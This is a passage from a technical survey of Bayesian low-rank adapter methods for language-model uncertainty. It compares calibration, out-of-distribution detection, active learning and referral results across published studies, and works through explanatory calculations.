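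Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, took on the problem of recognising wrong solutions. They noted that researchers had tested Bayesian adapters mainly on simple choice questions. Their method does no fine-tuning and adds low-rank Gaussian noise to the pretrained attention weights:

$$W = W_0 + U' \varepsilon^\top,$$

where $U'$ contains the leading left singular vectors of $W_0$ and $\varepsilon$ is a thin matrix of independent noise. The unperturbed model writes the solution. Noisy copies then predict each of its tokens, which gives a total, an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty per token, and TokUR adds these up over the solution.

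Summing over tokens raises a question that multiple-choice tests avoid, namely whether each sampled model should stay the same for the whole text. Suppose one sampled model always answers 17 and another always answers 42, whichever first digit is already on the page. Keeping each model fixed gives 17 and 42 a probability of 50% each. Averaging afresh at every digit gives 25% each to 17, 12, 47 and 42, although neither model would ever write 12 or 47. The exact posterior predictive avoids this by giving more weight to the samples that predicted the earlier tokens well:

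$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \approx \sum_{s} w_s\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta_s), \qquad w_s \propto p(y_{<t} \mid x, \theta_s).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$, and the weights $w_s$ sum to one. Zhang and colleagues use equal weights at every token. They describe keeping the model fixed throughout the sequence as incompatible with token-by-token generation, but computing the weights above requires only a running probability for each sample.

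Zhang and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty identified incorrect solutions better than the baselines on three mathematics benchmarks. This is evidence about ranking, not calibration, because the sum of token uncertainties is not a probability of being right. The sum also grows with length, so a long correct solution can receive a higher uncertainty score than a short wrong one. The method perturbs the model with noise that is not fitted to training data, so it does not produce a posterior in the usual sense.

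### Adapters around a zero update

Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, also leave the pretrained model unchanged, but they use data to shape the noise. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. At each step the decoder chooses which blanks to fill, and it doesn't revise them afterward. The model's confidence therefore affects the text as well as the user's trust in it.

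The BAYESER method attaches LoRA factors with $B = 0$ and a random $A$, so the update at the centre of the posterior is zero, and fits a Laplace approximation there. With $B$ at zero, changing $A$ alone has no effect on the model, so $A$ keeps its full prior variance and the data constrain only $B$. At each step, the method averages the predictions of ten sampled adapters and fills the blanks where the averaged prediction has the lowest entropy.

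Jiang and Park use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as the confidence for the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. They compare this confidence with whether the program runs correctly or the final answer is right. The table shows results for Dream-7B, with BAYESER at the settings they selected for calibration. "Entropy only" orders the blanks by the entropy of the unperturbed model.

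| Task | Standard accuracy | Standard ECE | Entropy-only accuracy | Entropy-only ECE | BAYESER accuracy | BAYESER ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6% | 29.2 | 57.0% | 29.0 | 56.7% | 16.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 30.9 | 57.3% | 27.3 | 55.1% | 20.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2% | 10.0 | 78.2% | 7.1 | 76.9% | 6.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 42.4% | 45.5 | 40.0% | 46.3 | 43.5% | 42.7 |
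| Countdown (planning) | 18.9% | 66.5 | 23.9% | 60.1 | 27.8% | 25.7 |

The posterior helped most on programming and Countdown. On GSM8K, the entropy of a single model gave most of that improvement. The gains didn't carry over reliably to a second model, LLaDA-8B. On Countdown, BAYESER lowered that model's accuracy from 35.1% to 28.8% and left its ECE at about 54.

Even the improved confidences predict correctness poorly. The Brier score here is the mean squared error of the single confidence given to each answer, so lower is better. On MBPP, BAYESER scored 0.256. Giving every program a confidence of 56.7%, BAYESER's accuracy, would score $0.567 \times 0.433 = 0.246$. A constant set this way also scores better than BAYESER on HumanEval, MATH500 and Countdown, but not on GSM8K.

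The prior precision $\lambda$ works much like a temperature here. On 128 programming problems, with random adapters in the last four layers, lowering $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 200 cut ECE from 25.2 to 5.0 but reduced accuracy from 59.4% to 46.1%. At $\lambda = 100$, the model solved none of the problems. Jiang and Park did not compare BAYESER with temperature scaling, which could lower the reported confidence of a finished text without changing the text.

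Jiang and Park tested whether epistemic uncertainty alone is a better guide than total entropy to which blank to fill next. With $\lambda = 500$ and random adapters in the last two layers, ordering the blanks by epistemic uncertainty solved 52.3% of the programming problems, while ordering them by total entropy solved 60.9%. They explain that the samples can give similar but uncertain predictions for a blank. Its epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero, even though the decoder should wait for more context before filling it.

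## Does the uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs, and does it improve decisions?

On familiar multiple-choice questions, a fitted temperature provides most of the benefit of an adapter posterior. A posterior could still be worth using if its uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data, or if that uncertainty improves decisions. There is little evidence so far that adapter posteriors detect unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary adapter does. They have done better in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label.

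### Why the uncertainty need not rise

Nothing in an adapter posterior directly measures how far an input lies from the training data. TFB, for example, adds equal noise in all the directions of its subspace. To first order, one layer then contributes a predictive variance of

$$\sigma^2\, \lVert U^\top u \rVert^2\, \lVert h \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations entering the layer, $u$ is the gradient at the layer's output, and the columns of $U$ span the outputs the adapter can change. In Llama and Qwen models, a normalisation step before the query and value matrices keeps the length of $h$ roughly constant. An unfamiliar input therefore raises the variance only if the prediction happens to be more sensitive to that layer's output.

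A Laplace approximation can in principle do better than SWAG. In the two-weight example, it keeps the full variance at the unfamiliar input (1, −1), where SWAG gives zero variance.

Total entropy can also rise on unfamiliar inputs without any posterior, because a single model's logits may shrink. A fair test of a Bayesian method therefore needs an ordinary adapter as a baseline.

### A grammar model reads news and film reviews

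Dubovik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (the CoLA task). They then showed it sentence pairs from news (MRPC) and film reviews (SST-2). AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separates these from CoLA test sentences:

| Method | Entropy, MRPC | Entropy, SST-2 | AUROC, MRPC | AUROC, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
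| LoRA-XS (core matrix, no posterior) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| LoRA with SWAG | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| B-LoRA-XS (core matrix with SWAG) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| LoRA with SWAG, epistemic part only | – | – | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| B-LoRA-XS, epistemic part only | – | – | 0.58 | 0.64 |

High entropy on unfamiliar inputs is useful only if entropy on familiar ones is lower. Plain LoRA's predictions are almost certain on text it was never trained to judge, while LoRA with SWAG and B-LoRA-XS both have higher mean entropies there. But LoRA with SWAG has an AUROC below 0.5, even though its mean entropies are nearly the same as those of B-LoRA-XS, so its entropy must be at least as high on the familiar sentences.

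Dubovik and colleagues credit the detection to both Bayesian learning and the projected subspace, but their results support the subspace more strongly. Moving from LoRA to the core matrix raised the AUROC in all four comparisons, whereas adding SWAG lowered it in three of four. One possible reason is that an adapter with so few parameters can't make its predictions as confident, so it preserves more of the pretrained model's uncertainty. The paper doesn't test this explanation or report error bars for AUROC. Mean entropies also varied widely between training runs, so an AUROC difference of 0.03 means little.

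Plain LoRA is a stronger baseline than its tiny entropies suggest, because AUROC depends only on how the entropies are ordered. On SST-2, its AUROC matches that of B-LoRA-XS. CoLA is a binary classification task, so temperature scaling would spread out plain LoRA's entropies without changing their order or the AUROC.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty should respond most to unfamiliar text, but it separated unfamiliar from familiar text poorly. SWAG's lack of variance in unconstrained directions may explain some of this. The test may also be misleading, because most news sentences and film reviews are grammatical, and a model that judges grammar well could be right to assign them high confidence.

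### Better detection with a different posterior

Epistemic uncertainty did much better in tests that Kuśmierczyk and colleagues published in October 2026, also with RoBERTa-large. For models trained to classify the sentiment of reviews, with news articles as the unfamiliar inputs, epistemic uncertainty alone reached an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 across training sets of 64 to 4,096 examples. For a model trained on news topics and shown film reviews, it reached 0.83 to 0.90.

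Any of several differences between the two experiments could explain the higher scores. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used a Laplace approximation instead of SWAG, made the whole LoRA adapter random instead of just a core matrix, linearised the network, and set the prior with their matching method. News articles may also be easier to tell from reviews than film reviews are from CoLA sentences.

The prior matters, because methods that shared the same trained adapter and differed only in $\lambda$ had different AUROCs. On the sentiment tasks, the matched prior gave a higher AUROC than marginal likelihood in all 34 runs and beat validation search in 30 of them. On news topics, validation search did slightly better than the matched prior. Marginal likelihood did badly there with few examples but had the highest AUROC with 4,096.

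In the two-weight model, $\lambda$ can affect how well the variance distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The variance is $2/(\lambda + 3.6)$ at the familiar input (1, 1) and $2/\lambda$ at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). With $\lambda = 0.2$ these are 0.53 and 10, but with $\lambda = 36$ they are 0.051 and 0.056, so an overly narrow prior gives the two inputs almost the same variance. In a large network, a very wide prior can give even familiar inputs enormous variance, because a few hundred examples leave most directions unconstrained.

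Kuśmierczyk and colleagues left the point estimate out of this test because it has no epistemic uncertainty. Its total entropy would still have been a useful baseline, given how well LoRA-XS did in the grammar test. The results show that an adapter posterior can be used to detect unfamiliar text, but not that it works better than an ordinary adapter.

### Harder questions from other subjects

A more common test of distribution shift trains a model on one set of questions and measures its calibration on others. Lin and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023, on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA. They tested it on the two ARC science sets, a small shift, and on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from MMLU, a larger one. The table averages their results within each group, with ECE in percentage points:

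| Method | OpenBookQA ECE | ARC ECE | ARC NLL | MMLU ECE | MMLU NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 9.8 | 19.0 | 1.17 | 35.5 | 2.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 0.78 | 18.2 | 1.41 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.74 | 17.2 | 1.39 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 7.5 | 0.72 | 19.2 | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 15.2 | 1.28 |

All the methods became much more overconfident on MMLU. Bayesian-LoRA was the best calibrated there, although BLoB had been better calibrated on OpenBookQA. Calibration on familiar questions therefore did not reliably predict which method would be best calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

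Absolute performance on MMLU is poor. Giving the four options equal probability yields an NLL of 1.39, so Laplace-LoRA was no better than guessing and BLoB was much worse. Bayesian-LoRA answered 43% of the questions correctly. If it had given every chosen answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy in that subject, its NLL would have been about 1.30, almost the same as its actual 1.28.

Temperature scaling halved the ECE on MMLU even though it applies the same correction to every question. But the comparison with the point estimate isn't exact. Accuracy on the engineering questions was 44.4% with temperature scaling and 41.2% without it. Temperature scaling can't change which answer ranks first, so the two results must come from different adapters. The standard deviations for Laplace-LoRA on the shifted questions are all zero, which suggests a single run.

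DALorRA, which randomly switches off components of the adapter, produced similar results on a newer model. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, again on OpenBookQA. DALorRA had the lowest ECE of all the methods on the two ARC sets, with 6.2 and 3.8 compared with 14.5 and 10.8 for the point estimate.

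On college chemistry and physics, its ECE was 14.6 and 15.5, less than half the point estimate's. BLoB did better on physics, with 12.3. SoRA, which learns which components to keep but has no posterior, was the best method on chemistry by both ECE and NLL. Each of these tests has only about 100 questions, so small differences between methods mean little. Zhang and colleagues did not include temperature scaling.

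Samplawski and colleagues consider this kind of test uninformative, because a model's score on MMLU depends mostly on what it learned in pretraining. They prefer a shift that changes only how a problem looks. In their Circuit Logic task, a model can be trained on drawings of Boolean circuits and tested on the same kind of problem written as formulas, or the reverse. With every method, models trained on drawings did well on formulas, but models trained on formulas did poorly on drawings. Uncertainty should therefore rise mainly when a model trained on formulas is tested on drawings, because its answers are less reliable there.

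### Noisy medical images

Samplawski and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about radiology images from the SLAKE dataset, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. The noise had a standard deviation between 1 and 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They evaluated each trained model ten times because the noise is random.

Accuracy fell and NLL rose for every method as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the average entropy of wrong answers stayed low for ordinary fine-tuning, with or without weight decay, and was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling was competitive with these four methods.

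A single fixed temperature can make a point estimate's confidence fall more on noisy inputs. Suppose noise reduces the logit of the model's answer from 6 to 3. Without scaling, the confidence falls only from 99.8% to 95%. With a temperature of 3, the logits become 2 and 1, so the confidence falls from 88% to 73%. The point estimate's logit had already dropped before scaling, but the drop barely changed the confidence because it was so close to 100%.

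Entropy on wrong answers is an incomplete measure, because a model that has high entropy on every question would score well. Comparing it with entropy on correct answers would show whether uncertainty is higher when the model is wrong.

### Does higher uncertainty go with larger errors?

Coscia and colleagues tested whether higher predicted uncertainty went with larger errors when a pretrained materials model was used to predict the band gaps of metal-organic frameworks. They ranked the test materials by uncertainty and by error, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). BaLoRA scored 0.346, compared with 0.309 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters and 0.259 for an ensemble of DoRA adapters, a LoRA variant. BaLoRA needed only one training run, and averaging more samples improved its score.

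Coscia and colleagues call all these correlations moderate, but even perfect uncertainty estimates wouldn't give a correlation of 1, because a very uncertain prediction can turn out right by luck. Suppose errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times as large for half the materials as for the other half, and the model's uncertainty estimates correctly identify which half each material belongs to. If one material is drawn at random from each half, the more uncertain one has the larger error only 80% of the time, and the correlation across all the materials is about 0.51.

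This result provides little evidence about epistemic uncertainty, because BaLoRA's input-dependent noise can reflect how hard a material is to predict without estimating how much the model would improve with more data.

For generated text, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among answers from different posterior samples. On open-ended trivia questions, DALorRA's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.819 for BLoB and 0.807 for TFB. These values are too close to separate the methods. A single model's answers also vary when it chooses words at random. Comparing agreement among those answers with agreement among the posterior samples' answers would show how much the posterior contributes.

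### Active learning by disagreement

The active-learning procedure of Samplawski and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose ten questions at random from the unlabelled pool, obtain their answers, and train an adapter on them for 1,000 steps.
2. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the rest of the pool.
3. Predict each answer with ten samples from the posterior, and calculate the epistemic part of the uncertainty.
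4. Obtain answers to the ten questions with the highest scores, and add them to the training set.
5. Train a new adapter from scratch on the larger set, and repeat from step 2.

The score in step 3 is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The table shows how it differs from total entropy for three yes-or-no questions and two posterior samples:

| Probability of "yes" from each sample | Total entropy (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
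|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Total entropy is highest for the top question, where the samples already agree, while BALD is highest for the middle one. However, BALD scores each question separately, so the ten highest-scoring questions could all resolve the same disagreement among the samples.

Samplawski and colleagues ran this procedure with Qwen3-VL-8B on symbolic regression, their task of matching plots to formulas. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did best, followed by ensembles and TFB, while BLoB did about as well as dropout. The adapter's rank made little difference. These results appear only as curves, so it is hard to say how many labels were saved.

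The ranking is quite different from the calibration tests, where BLoB was among the best methods and TFB left much of the overconfidence in place. Active learning uses only the order of the scores. If the noise adds a small variance $v$ to the logit of a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$, the BALD score in natural units is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\, v.$$

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise multiplies every score by four and leaves their order unchanged. TFB can therefore add too little noise for good calibration, and its scores can still identify useful questions. But if $v$ were the same for every question, the order would depend only on $p$, and choosing questions by an ordinary adapter's entropy would give the same selection.

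ScalaBL's result depends heavily on the amount of training data. With all 10,000 training examples, it had a worse NLL on this task than ordinary fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that its small subspace provides useful regularisation when labels are scarce. They suspect that Laplace-LoRA suffers from a poor curvature estimate, since its first estimate comes from ten examples.

ScalaBL's success may come from regularisation rather than from selecting better questions. The point-estimate methods used total entropy to select questions, so the comparison varied both the training method and the selection rule. Training every method on the same randomly chosen questions would show how much better ScalaBL is without active selection. Using total entropy to select questions for ScalaBL would show what the epistemic part of its uncertainty adds.

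Choosing ten questions to label requires scoring 1,000 candidates with ten samples each, which takes 10,000 runs of the network and is the slowest part of the procedure. That computation could be worthwhile when a label requires a specialist or a laboratory experiment, but a computer generates the formulas and plots in this task, so the labels cost almost nothing.

### Handing questions over

Lin and colleagues argue that better calibration improves decisions such as when to pass a question to a larger model. This is plausible when the decision depends on a fixed threshold. If a wrong answer incurs a loss of 10 and asking a human incurs a loss of 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 90%. A model that assigns 97% probability to its answers but is right 75% of the time will answer anyway, for an average loss of 2.5 instead of 1.

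Calibration matters less when the number of referrals is fixed, because only the ranking of cases by uncertainty then determines which ones are referred. The calibration results that Lin and colleagues cite don't measure the quality of that ranking or the consequences of the referral decisions.

### Bayesian optimisation and reward models

Samplawski and colleagues suggest that their active-learning results may extend to other decision problems. Bayesian optimisation and reward modelling are natural candidates, but no study in this section, including theirs, tests either one.

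Bayesian optimisation searches for the best of many candidates, such as materials or molecules, when each experiment is expensive. One common rule chooses the candidate with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and a best result of $f^*$, this is

$$(m - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m - f^*}{s},$$

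where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian.

Suppose the best result so far is 1. A safe candidate with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.054. An unfamiliar candidate with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has an expected improvement of 0.115, so the rule selects it. If freezing weights made the unfamiliar candidate's variance 20 times too small, as at (1, −1) in the two-weight example, its expected improvement would fall to 0.006 and the rule would select the safe candidate. Training only an adapter could therefore stop the search from exploring, even if the model were well calibrated on familiar candidates.

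The band-gap experiment comes closest to this use, but Coscia and colleagues did not use the uncertainty to choose new materials. An active search would also have to handle candidates increasingly unlike the training data.

A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use it to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model. Choosing the answer with the highest score also favors answers that the reward model overrates. If 16 answers are equally good and each score has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score is too high by about 1.8 on average.

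One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from each score based on its posterior uncertainty. This helps only if the posterior variance is higher for the overrated answers than for the others. If every answer had the same variance, the penalty would leave the ranking unchanged, and the same overrated answer would still rank first.
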